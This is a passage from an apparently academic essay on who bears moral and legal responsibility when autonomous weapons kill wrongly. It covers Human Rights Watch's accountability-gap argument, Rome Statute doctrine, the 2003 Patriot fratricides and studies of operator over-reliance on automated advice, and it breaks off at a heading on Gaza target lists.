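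Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's dilemma does not affect the retribution gap, because that gap does not require blame to be fitting. It exists whenever people want to blame someone and no one deserves it. The gap is widest if the massacre was, as far as the humans were concerned, a pure accident. The retribution gap is therefore different from Sparrow's problem. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* presents Sparrow's objection as the claim that there will be no one to punish because no one is morally responsible. Danaher adds a testable prediction about how people will react.

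For *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen surveyed people in the United States, Japan and Germany. They presented a scenario based on Sparrow's example and asked participants to judge moral responsibility. Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous system itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. Kneer and Christen conclude that people have strong retributive inclinations, which conflict with the idea that in some cases nobody is to blame.

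This supports Danaher, at least for imaginary cases. It does not show who deserves blame, because people can be wrong about this even when they agree and feel strongly. In 1386 a court in Falaise, in Normandy, hanged a sow for killing a child, and nobody now takes this as evidence that the sow was guilty. The wording of the example could also matter. Sparrow describes a machine that knows what it is doing and may want revenge, and a reader who takes this at face value might well think of it as a person. Other readers who call the machine "responsible" may mean only that it caused the deaths, since the word is as ambiguous for them as it is for philosophers.

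Someone who agrees with Strawson that responsibility depends on our practice of blaming might give the survey more weight. If people everywhere came to resent machines and treat them as offenders, the practice would have changed. But the practice also includes rules for correcting first reactions. We are supposed to calm down, hear the excuse and withdraw the blame if the excuse is good. A single judgement about a short story leaves out most of this.

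The survey is more useful as a warning to those dealing with the aftermath of a real attack. A commander who ignored the error rate may get off too lightly if the public tends to blame the machine. But if the public wants a human culprit, a commander who took every reasonable precaution may be put on trial, which is the injustice to officers that Sparrow feared.

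## Human Rights Watch's argument that the law leaves no one accountable

Sparrow thought it would be unjust to punish anyone for a robot's war crime, whereas human-rights lawyers worry that courts would be unable to punish even people who deserve it. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, examines the ways a court might hold someone liable for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon and finds obstacles to all of them. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among the governments that raised this argument at the United Nations in May 2025.

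Human Rights Watch uses "accountability" to mean personal accountability, which punishes a particular offender to deter others and give the victims some satisfaction. It accepts that one could assign responsibility "relatively easily" to the state that used the weapon. It therefore claims that no individual or company would face a penalty, which is narrower than claiming that nobody would have to answer for the killing.

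Human Rights Watch also uses the phrase "criminal act" in an unusual way, to mean only the outward part of a crime, such as an attack on civilians. A crime normally has a mental part too, such as the intention to attack them. On this usage, a machine can commit a criminal act without a crime taking place, and so can a soldier who shoots a shepherd he reasonably takes for a sniper. Few people would say that the law has failed if the soldier stays out of prison. An accountability gap requires a wrongful harm, so for each route to court we need to ask whether anyone did wrong.

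### Direct criminal responsibility

A person is directly responsible for a war crime if they commit, plan or order it. Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon can't be a defendant because it has no guilty mind, international courts try only human beings, and a machine can't suffer from punishment or learn from it. That creates a gap in accountability only if no human can be tried for the crime instead.

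The obstacle to convicting the person who deployed the weapon is the mental element of the crime. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, the Court can convict only someone who acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different requirement. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. That awareness also counts as knowledge, as does awareness that a circumstance exists.

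The Court's judges have read the word "will" in Article 30 as requiring something close to certainty, which excludes recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk). An officer who sends a weapon into a market to kill the shoppers intends their deaths, but one who only thinks the weapon might attack them by mistake does not. The commander whose weapon had a 2% error rate faced a 64% chance of at least one error in 50 engagements, which is well short of certainty. For the war crime of attacking civilians, the prosecution must also show that the accused intentionally directed the attack at them.

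Other courts may be less demanding. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that a "wilful" attack on civilians could be a reckless one, so a commander who ignored a bad error rate might be guilty before one court and not before another. Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts* that nobody is directly liable unless some person acted wilfully, whether we compare the weapon to a missile or to a soldier who goes rogue. But if we treat it as a missile, she would hold the deployer liable for using it despite foreseeing a reasonable likelihood of civilian harm, which is closer to the tribunal's approach.

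On this route, fault is missing, or at least the degree of fault that the crime requires. A reckless commander is to blame for the deaths but may fall outside Article 30, which is a real gap. A careful commander also escapes conviction, but she has an excuse, so there is no gap in her case.

Human Rights Watch also argues that responsibility would be hard to prove, because operators and programmers both give the weapon something like orders and each could blame the other. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) goes further, concluding that no single actor can definitively be held responsible because the machine, its developers and its operators divide the decisions among them. This does not follow, because several people can be responsible for the same act. Courts often convict several people of the same crime, and the sinking of the *Herald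 of Free Enterprise* showed that several people can be at fault even when it is hard to say how much each is to blame. Dividing the decisions makes an investigation harder, but it may also increase the number of people who can be investigated.

### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can also convict a commander for failing to deal with her subordinates' crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets three requirements for such a case against a military commander.

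- Control: the forces that committed the crimes were under her effective command and control, or her effective authority and control.
- Knowledge: she knew, or owing to the circumstances at the time should have known, that they were committing or about to commit the crimes.
- Failure to act: she did not take all the necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

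The crimes must also have resulted from her failure to control her forces properly.

Human Rights Watch works from the customary version of command responsibility, which has much the same structure, and finds four obstacles. The most serious is that the subordinate must have committed a crime. A machine can't commit one because it can't have a guilty mind, so there is no crime that the commander failed to prevent or punish. If this is right, it defeats the prosecution on its own, and the other three obstacles matter only if a court decides to overlook it.

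The second obstacle is knowledge. Under the customary rule, a commander must have received information alarming enough to call for further inquiry, and carelessly failing to obtain it is not enough. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful attack would put the commander on notice about that robot only, or about every robot of the same model. The answer may help the prosecution, since a drone whose software leads it to bomb an ambulance casts suspicion on every drone with the same software, whereas one private's murder of a prisoner is weak evidence about other privates.

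Human Rights Watch is most concerned that a robot could commit repeated criminal acts before a first warning gave anyone a duty to stop it. But a commander who receives no warning of repeated acts has probably not been checking what her weapons hit. She seems more likely to be liable for this under the words "should have known" in Article 28 than under the customary rule. A pre-trial chamber of the International Criminal Court, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, read those words as imposing an active duty on commanders to find out what their troops are doing.

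The third obstacle is that the commander may be unable to prevent or punish the act. Nobody can punish a robot, and it may attack too quickly for anyone to intervene, or after its radio link has failed. In these cases the commander lacks control at the time of the attack. Human Rights Watch concedes in a note that she could have kept the weapon on the ground, but replies that doing so when no crime was foreseeable would defeat the purpose of having it. That is true, but she is not at fault unless a crime was foreseeable, in which case the military advantage of using the weapon doesn't excuse her.

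The fourth obstacle is that the commander may lack "effective control" over the weapon because of its speed, a programming error or a broken link. This misapplies the term, which in command responsibility means authority over subordinates, shown by the practical ability to prevent or punish their crimes. Such authority depends on whether subordinates obey, not on official rank, so a rebel leader can have it and a colonel can lack it. Nobody has this authority over a missile or a landmine either, so its absence is not a defect specific to autonomous weapons. Whether someone can call off an attack is important, but that is a question about control of a weapon, which the third obstacle already covers.

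Command responsibility still covers crimes by the people who operate the weapon. If operators deliberately set a weapon to attack everyone in a village, they commit a crime, and a commander who finds out and does nothing is liable for failing to stop or report them. Even then, a conviction is far from certain. The International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 for his troops' crimes in the Central African Republic, but its appeals judges acquitted him two years later. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do from another country.

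### Command as a model for controlling weapons

In 2021, Miller proposed command responsibility as a model for the control that people should have over autonomous weapons. The idea is attractive partly because a commander already has to control people who make their own decisions. She needs real authority, enough information to recognise trouble, and the willingness to act on it, but she doesn't need to know where every rifle is pointing.

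On this view, a commander with 20 autonomous drones should be able to restrict where they fly and call them back. She should understand their behavior well enough to know what would count as a warning. After an unexplained strike, she should ground the drones and send their records to investigators. This seems a sensible account of her duties, and it may give her more control than a rule that someone must approve each shot, if that person has only a few seconds to think.

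But replacing the subordinate with a machine removes important safeguards. A soldier can refuse a plainly unlawful order or report a comrade who carries one out. The threat of a court martial also helps make a commander's authority effective. A commander can't deter a drone with punishment, so her control depends entirely on being able to prevent the attack, which is hardest when the weapon is fast or out of contact.

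The commander's liability is also meant to be additional to the soldier's. If a soldier murders a prisoner and his commander ignores it, both can be tried, but if a machine kills the prisoner, at most the commander can be. Article 28 does not cover her, because no subordinate has committed a crime. Miller's model can therefore help us decide how much control a commander should have, but it can't establish the guilt that a court would need to find.

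Miller's model describes what we should expect of a person in a certain role. Hin-Yan Liu, in *Refining Responsibility* (2016), warns against treating such duties as the whole of responsibility. He distinguishes two kinds of responsibility gap. The machine creates the first kind when it acts so independently that no human meets the conditions for responsibility. The second kind arises when role responsibility replaces causal responsibility, so that investigators ask only whether everyone did their job when we wanted to know who caused the deaths.

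Suppose an autonomous weapon kills the guests at a wedding. The engineer ran every required test, the operator followed the checklist, and the commander consulted her legal adviser. An inquiry finds that each of them carried out their duties, and concludes that no one is responsible. The same could happen with an ordinary guided bomb if nobody's duties included checking whether the building was in use that day, so the weapon's autonomy need not be the cause.

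Liu's distinction matters because the two gaps need different remedies. The first might require limits on the weapon's independence, while the second requires rewriting people's duties so that checking the building is somebody's job. Looking past people's roles keeps an inquiry from stopping too soon, though it may still not identify a culprit, because causing a death is not enough for blame.

### Suing the armed forces and the makers

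If prosecution fails, victims might sue for damages. Human Rights Watch focuses on the United States, which makes many of the relevant weapons and has a reputation for being friendly to plaintiffs. The organization reasons that victims who can't win there are unlikely to win elsewhere.

The American government is immune from civil suits unless it agrees to them. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits many suits, but makes exceptions for policy decisions, combat in wartime, and claims that arise in a foreign country. Buying an autonomous weapon would probably fall under the policy exception, and using it abroad under the other two. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed all 290 people on board. When relatives of the dead sued, an American court held that the combat exception barred their claim.

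Manufacturers share much of this protection. A contractor is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the contractor did not hide any danger it knew of. Courts have also protected contractors from claims arising from combat. The maker of the air-defence weapon that hit Flight 655 escaped liability, as did the maker of a missile that struck friendly forces near the border between Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

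Even without these immunities, victims would have to show that the weapon was defective. A court can infer a manufacturing defect when a car's brakes fail, because properly made brakes don't do that, but it can't infer one merely because a weapon killed civilians. The laws of war permit attacks that kill some civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Victims could instead claim that the design was bad, but they would need to pay experts to propose a better one. They might find few similar weapons to compare it with, and the government could refuse to release the details.

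Most of these suits lack a court able to hear them. This is a serious failing, but autonomous weapons did not create it. People on the *Vincennes* decided to fire, and the families still had no case. The difficulty of proving a defect in learning software is newer, although other complicated weapons would raise similar problems.

Human Rights Watch also considers a scheme to pay victims without proof of fault, as some countries do for people injured by vaccines. It objects, rightly it seems, that such a scheme would neither condemn anyone nor do much to deter future harm.

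### What changed in the 2025 report

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) keeps the conclusion that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap. It presents the gap mainly as a violation of the right to a remedy, which obliges states to investigate serious abuses, prosecute those responsible and make reparation. The 2015 report also mentioned this right, but the 2025 report applies the argument to policing as well. If a police robot shot a protester, the gap would breach human-rights law even in peacetime.

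The discussion of command responsibility is shorter. It treats the operator as the machine's commander and lists only two obstacles: it is hard to know what the machine will do, and hard to prevent or punish it. Leaving out effective control improves the argument, but Human Rights Watch also leaves out the strongest of the original four obstacles, that a machine can't commit a crime.

The report gives more attention to opacity. Human Rights Watch argues that operators could not predict or prevent harmful decisions by deep-learning systems, which use neural networks of the kind that worried Matthias. Unpredictability is a weak excuse for an operator who knew she could not predict what the weapon would do and used it near civilians anyway. The argument about answerability is stronger, because the family of someone killed by such a weapon might never learn why it targeted him.

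The right to a remedy may help address this lack of accountability. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, a state's failure to investigate an alleged violation can itself breach the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A state therefore can't refuse to investigate a death on the ground that a machine caused it. The investigation might not lead to a trial, but it would give the family someone to question.

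Human Rights Watch has also changed what it asks for. In 2015 it wanted a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, and warned that permitting them in limited circumstances would allow the cases in which no one could be punished. In 2025 it asked for a treaty to prohibit weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control, and to regulate the others. This is partly because the new report covers a broader class of autonomous weapons, including missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which Human Rights Watch classed only as precursors in 2015.

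### The responsibility of states

International law can hold a state responsible even when it can't hold any individual responsible. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state acts wrongfully if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it, even when they exceed their orders. A state that breaches an obligation must end the violation if it is continuing and make full reparation for the harm. These general rules do not require fault, although a particular obligation may.

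So if an army launches an autonomous weapon that attacks a village in breach of the laws of war, the state can't escape responsibility by saying that the machine acted on its own. But the state's responsibility doesn't settle whether the commander, the operator or the engineer should be punished. The articles explicitly leave the responsibility of individuals open, and under the Rome Statute, convicting individuals does not affect the responsibility of states. A state can pay for a destroyed village without demoting anyone. Even a system of "war torts", which would make states pay more often, would not change this.

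It is also hard to bring a state to court. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012 it held that Germany was immune from civil suits in Italian courts even for serious violations of the laws of war. The survivors of the village may therefore have a good claim but no court that can hear it.

The British government holds that existing law has no accountability gap. Its 2011 military doctrine on unmanned aircraft stated that legal responsibility for any military activity remains with the last person to issue the command authorising it. This correctly implies that investigators would always have someone to question. The officer who issued the command is also accountable if a court martial can try her.

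But the British rule doesn't show that a court could convict her. Being the last person to authorise an attack does not give her the intent and knowledge that Article 30 requires. The rule identifies her role, but the prosecution would still have to prove what she did wrong. If the court convicted her without that proof, it would close the accountability gap only by punishing an innocent officer.

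### Whether human error is any different

Human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, and courts rarely punish them. Kevin Jon Heller (2023) thinks this considerably weakens the accountability objection. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, in the Harvard National Security Journal, gives the example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle he believes to be an enemy tank. If he is wrong, he has not committed a war crime. A soldier whose normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians has not committed one either. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons raise a special problem only if they would widen the existing accountability gap. He expects them eventually to recognise targets better than humans do, and so to make fewer such mistakes.

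Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, applies the same kind of comparison to lawfulness in general. He would allow a state to use an autonomous weapon only if the state can show that the weapon complies with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers.

Heller is right that if we object to a machine's honest mistakes on the ground that nobody goes to prison for them, we must object to a soldier's too. But it is unclear whether we should measure the accountability gap by the proportion of attacks that end in unpunished errors or by the number of those errors. Suppose, for illustration, that human crews carry out 1,000 attacks and wrongly hit civilians in 3% of them, which makes 30 unpunished errors. Autonomous weapons might err in only 1% of attacks, but if they are so cheap that the army launches 5,000, there will be 50 unpunished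 errors.

Militaries also sometimes sanction human errors. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, because its crew had mistaken the building for one that the Taliban held. American investigators concluded that this was not a war crime, since nobody had meant to attack a hospital. There was no criminal trial, but the military disciplined 16 people, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command. Many people thought this far too lenient, but the military could use the same measures on officers who deploy an autonomous weapon carelessly.

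Bo replied to Heller in the same journal in 2025, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. Bo agrees that an accountability gap already exists and thinks it is wider than Heller suggests. The law mainly criminalises intended harm, governments lack the will to deal with unintended harm, and officials tend to regard mistakes as inevitable. After a bad strike, the analyst can say that the commander wanted a low casualty estimate, and the commander can say that he relied on the estimate. Bo denies that we have to accept this, and suspects that people often say "mistake" to hide failures in how an army chooses its targets.

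Bo also doubts that we can compare human errors with machine errors. There are few reliable figures for human errors, and autonomous weapons usually belong to larger systems in which people label data, write software and supervise operations. A person's error can lead to a machine error, and vice versa. The wrong person may also be blamed. After some aircraft accidents, investigators focused on the pilots even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

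Bo expects criminal law to pay more attention to omissions, such as a failure to supervise, and to whether people could foresee the risk they took. These are predictions and proposals, because at the time of writing no one had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system. Bo also admits that it may be impossible to establish what caused the harm if the system is opaque.

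Bo's answer to Heller is good if the existing gap protects people who are at fault. A law that convicted everyone who made an honest and reasonable mistake would be worse than the gap, but many of the people who escape punishment now were reckless or careless. A long history of letting them go does not justify continuing to do so. Heller's comparison still helps decide what the new law should cover, because it would be strange to punish an officer for recklessly deploying an autonomous drone but not for recklessly dropping an ordinary bomb on the same street.

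### The accountability gaps that remain

The criminal law has no gap if someone uses an autonomous weapon to commit murder, and Human Rights Watch agrees. There is also no gap if everyone took proper care and the deaths were an accident.

The most important new gap created by the weapon's autonomy concerns a careless commander. Suppose she ignores signs that her platoon is murdering prisoners. Under Article 28 she can be guilty because she should have known. Now suppose she replaces the platoon with autonomous drones and ignores equally clear signs that they are attacking people who have surrendered. Article 28 no longer applies, because the drones are not subordinates and have committed no crime. Under Article 30 she can be convicted only if she was aware that further attacks of this kind would occur. The International Criminal Court can therefore convict her for carelessness in the first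 case but not for the same carelessness in the second.

A state could close this gap in its own law by making it a crime to deploy a weapon recklessly or supervise it negligently. Some armed forces can already punish dereliction of duty. Human Rights Watch discusses negligence as a basis for civil suits but gives little attention to military discipline or a new criminal offence. Its argument therefore doesn't show that a ban is the only way to make such a commander accountable.

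The other gaps come mainly from the difficulty of finding a court and a willing prosecutor. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the International Criminal Court, which can usually try their soldiers only for crimes on the territory of a state that has accepted its jurisdiction. Governments are often reluctant to try their own soldiers, and immunity blocks many civil suits. These gaps may matter more to victims than anything specific to autonomous weapons. Banning the weapons would not close them, since people who kill with rifles and ordinary bombs already benefit from them.

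## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: operators who could have intervened

American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. In both cases, soldiers could have prevented or stopped the attack. The incidents are a good test of whether this means at least one of those soldiers must be to blame, because several official inquiries examined them.

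A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station where a crew watches a screen. Its computer classifies each object on the radar by the way it flies and by whether it responds to an identification signal. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery cannot fire until an operator authorises the attack. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, which makes it an autonomous weapon with a person on the loop. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

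Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thinks the automatic mode never suited the system. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for fighting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower airspace, which is more cluttered, so mistakes are more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But incoming ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to manage each step, so crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War.

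### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq at 2:48 a.m. local time. The board described the shootdown as follows.

1. The Tornado began its descent. Its flight path now matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.
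2. A symbol appeared on the crew's screen, showing such a missile coming directly towards them.
3. The battery sent the aircraft an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. It got no answer.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

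The board thought the criteria were much too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. Nobody had loaded the Patriot battery with the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributing factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered that signal either.

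The crew also lacked their communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that a machine was in charge. The crew had no wider picture of the air traffic around them.

If the operators had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

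### The F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a chance to double-check before a battery fired. Hawley reports that they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so a launcher could not fire until someone returned it to "ready".

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala, in central Iraq. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to a command centre. Seconds later, a second battery reported one too, and its crew concluded that the missile was heading for them. The two reports made everyone more confident, perhaps more than was justified. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar, and if the same interference misled both batteries, the second report did not independently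 confirm the first.

The tactical director, who was in charge at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit. Its seeker found the F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

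The Washington Post reported instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The difference matters because someone who only orders launchers to be ready has not decided to fire. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's unofficial copy of an NBC report, quotes the military's summary, according to which the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and violated proper procedures in doing so. If the copy is accurate, this wording fits Hawley's version better.

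### Who controlled what

The people at the screens had control over the firing, but many others had control over whether the screens were right.

| What | Who could have changed it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The launch at the Tornado | The battery's crew | In about one minute |
| The launch at the F/A-18 | The tactical director and the batteries' crews | Mainly before the order to make the launchers ready |
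| The classification criteria | Those who wrote and approved them | Before the war |
| Training and firing doctrine | The US Army | Over several years |
| Identification equipment | The RAF for the Tornado's transponder, the US Army for the battery's codes | Before the flight |
| Return routes for aircraft | Coalition air planners | Before the flight |

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that no one had properly fixed it. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operating procedures. These would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

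This ratio makes even a very accurate system dangerous. Suppose the computer misclassified only one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it would raise about four false alarms. With nine real missiles, about 4 of the 13 alarms, or 31%, would be false. A crew could be right that the computer almost never misclassifies an aircraft as a missile and still be wrong to trust an alarm without checking it. The planners were in a much better position than a crew to do this calculation.

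### Formal power and fair opportunity

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado controlled the launch, since they could have held their fire. Whether they were to blame depends on the other conditions for responsibility, of which knowledge is the doubtful one. They did not know the aircraft was friendly, and their ignorance seems to excuse them, because their screen showed it as a missile, the aircraft did not answer, and they had no one to ask in the time available.

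H. L. A. Hart argued that it is fair to punish people only if they had both the capacity to obey the law and a fair opportunity to use it. Similarly, a working button gives operators the formal power to intervene, but a fair opportunity also requires some sign that the machine may be wrong, enough time and information to check, and training in how to do so. Waiting should also be reasonable, and if the Tornado had been a missile, a crew who waited too long might have died.

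Suppose the neighbouring battery had radioed that two Tornados were coming home along that path. The crew would have had the same controls and the same minute to decide, but firing without checking again would have been much harder to excuse. Being able to stop the launch is therefore not enough to make the crew blameworthy; they must also have had a fair opportunity to see that they should stop it.

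The tactical director is a harder case. According to Hawley, an army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the director for failing to terminate the engagement after the launch, on the grounds that there was enough evidence by then to do so. Hawley thinks the board's judgment was hindsight bias. The short time available supports him. NBC News Clone reports that White's father, who had spoken to Navy officials, said the missiles destroyed the plane less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch.

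The order to make the launchers ready is more open to blame. Someone with authority over several batteries should know which mode they are in, especially when a mistake about the mode can turn a precaution into an attack. But the standby arrangement was at most ten days old, and if nobody had explained that "ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode, much of the fault lies with those who introduced the arrangement. It is hard to say more without knowing what the director had been told.

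Those who shaped the system before the war had more time and more warnings. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the risks of automated air defence, and says he tried to persuade the army's developers to be cautious but failed. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses in the 1991 war. The army still went on to reduce its crews' experience and training. If the right people received Hawley's warning and ignored it, they may be indirectly to blame, as the drunken captain is.

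But we should be as careful about blaming the officers as about blaming the crews. Hawley's paper was unpublished at the time, and we can't tell from his account which officers understood the danger and could have acted on it. The officers also had to prepare for real missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of them hurt anyone. There is a good case that the army as an institution was at fault, but a weaker one against any particular person.

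### Operators who absorb the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology's reputation. The public and the press blame the nearest person, even if that person had little control over what went wrong.

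One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped when the angle became extreme and started again whenever a pilot began to correct it. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

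Elish argues that the mistakes of designers, managers and regulators are left out of the story, not that the pilots made none. She doesn't think this always happens. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the investigation had already faulted the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public.

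The Patriot inquiries mostly avoided the mistake Elish describes. The RAF board listed faults in the criteria, rules, training, equipment and routes. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told the House of Commons that "no single cause was to blame". The proposed reprimand of the tactical director fits Elish's argument better, because it focused on what one person failed to do in the last few seconds.

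A good reply to Elish is that people who accept a post also accept its duties. The men in the Tornado could not protect themselves from a Patriot battery, so their lives depended on someone at the screen staying alert. If operators could always plead that the machine misled them, there would be little point in having them. American aviation rules, which Elish quotes, make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does.

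This reply explains why we would blame an operator who fell asleep or watched a film on duty. But a duty of vigilance requires only reasonable care, and an operator who takes reasonable care can still miss an error. What the post demands also matters. An American general described Patriot duty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks reliable supervision of such a system may be more than we can reasonably expect of anyone. Soldiers are also less free than civilians to turn down a post or to insist on better training for it.

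If operators have a duty to watch for rare errors, whoever gives them that duty must also give them the means to catch those errors. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over Patriot, with changes to the software, displays and training. Without the training, more control would mainly give crews more decisions they were not equipped to make.

### Experiments on automated advice

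How much we should excuse an operator for trusting a machine depends partly on how hard it is to avoid trusting it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied this with a task similar to the Patriot crew's. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The two groups were similar in age, and all the participants had attended university.

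In each of ten rounds, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, either from an AI or from a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was correct, and told participants either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that the testing and training were still under way.

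The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%. (The summary tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but a similar ratio.) Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets, but what they had heard about its testing made much more. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was supposedly well tested, and 4.6% when it was not.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's, and suggest that military education may help. This is plausible, but the cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, so they had less reason to change their minds. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 but the cadets in 2025, and no lives were at stake in either survey.

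These results suggest that over-reliance isn't inevitable, so an operator who has had good training and a fair chance to check can't excuse it simply as human nature. But they also suggest that soldiers trust a system more when their superiors vouch for it. The army had told the Patriot crews to trust theirs, which strengthens the crews' excuse and the case against those who trained them. The crews were also in a harder position than the cadets, who made their own judgement before they heard the advice, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol first.

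Time pressure may worsen the errors operators make when they rely on automated advice. *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often. It did make them rely more heavily on the AI, which appeared to make the resulting errors more serious. We can't assume the effect would be the same in a Patriot battery, where operators may be under missile attack.

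Telling operators to distrust their machines would not help either. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. Operators have to know when to trust the system, and learning this takes time and training.

### Sanctions and explanations

No one was punished for either shootdown. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew in the Tornado case and neither charged nor disciplined anyone. In the F/A-18 case, a reprimand had been recommended, but a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted".

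The lack of punishment does not show that the soldiers were unaccountable, since the army investigated them and could have disciplined them. The army may have been too lenient with its own people, but if the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had an excuse, leaving them unpunished was right. It is less clear whether anyone seriously considered sanctions for those responsible for the criteria and the training.

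The navy judged a more recent case more harshly. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook two American F/A-18s for enemies and shot one down. According to Task & Purpose, investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The U.S. Navy announced that it had taken "appropriate accountability actions". It may well have held the right people to account, but outsiders cannot check because an official declined to disclose what the actions were.

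The British inquiry did better at obtaining explanations. The RAF board took evidence from British and American witnesses and received information from the American investigators. The Ministry of Defence then explained in a published summary why the crew fired and why the computer's criteria were so broad. The minister placed copies in the library of the House of Commons, where members of parliament could read them and ask him questions.

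The Americans gave a less complete account of the F/A-18 shootdown. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings, and The Washington Post noted that the summary did not explain how the operators had mistaken a plane for a much faster missile. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot's performance is classified. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, said he did not hold the young men responsible and did not want anyone punished. The military may still have owed him a fuller explanation of why two batteries and a command centre had all taken his son's plane for a missile.

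## AI-generated target lists in Gaza: who can explain why a person was targeted

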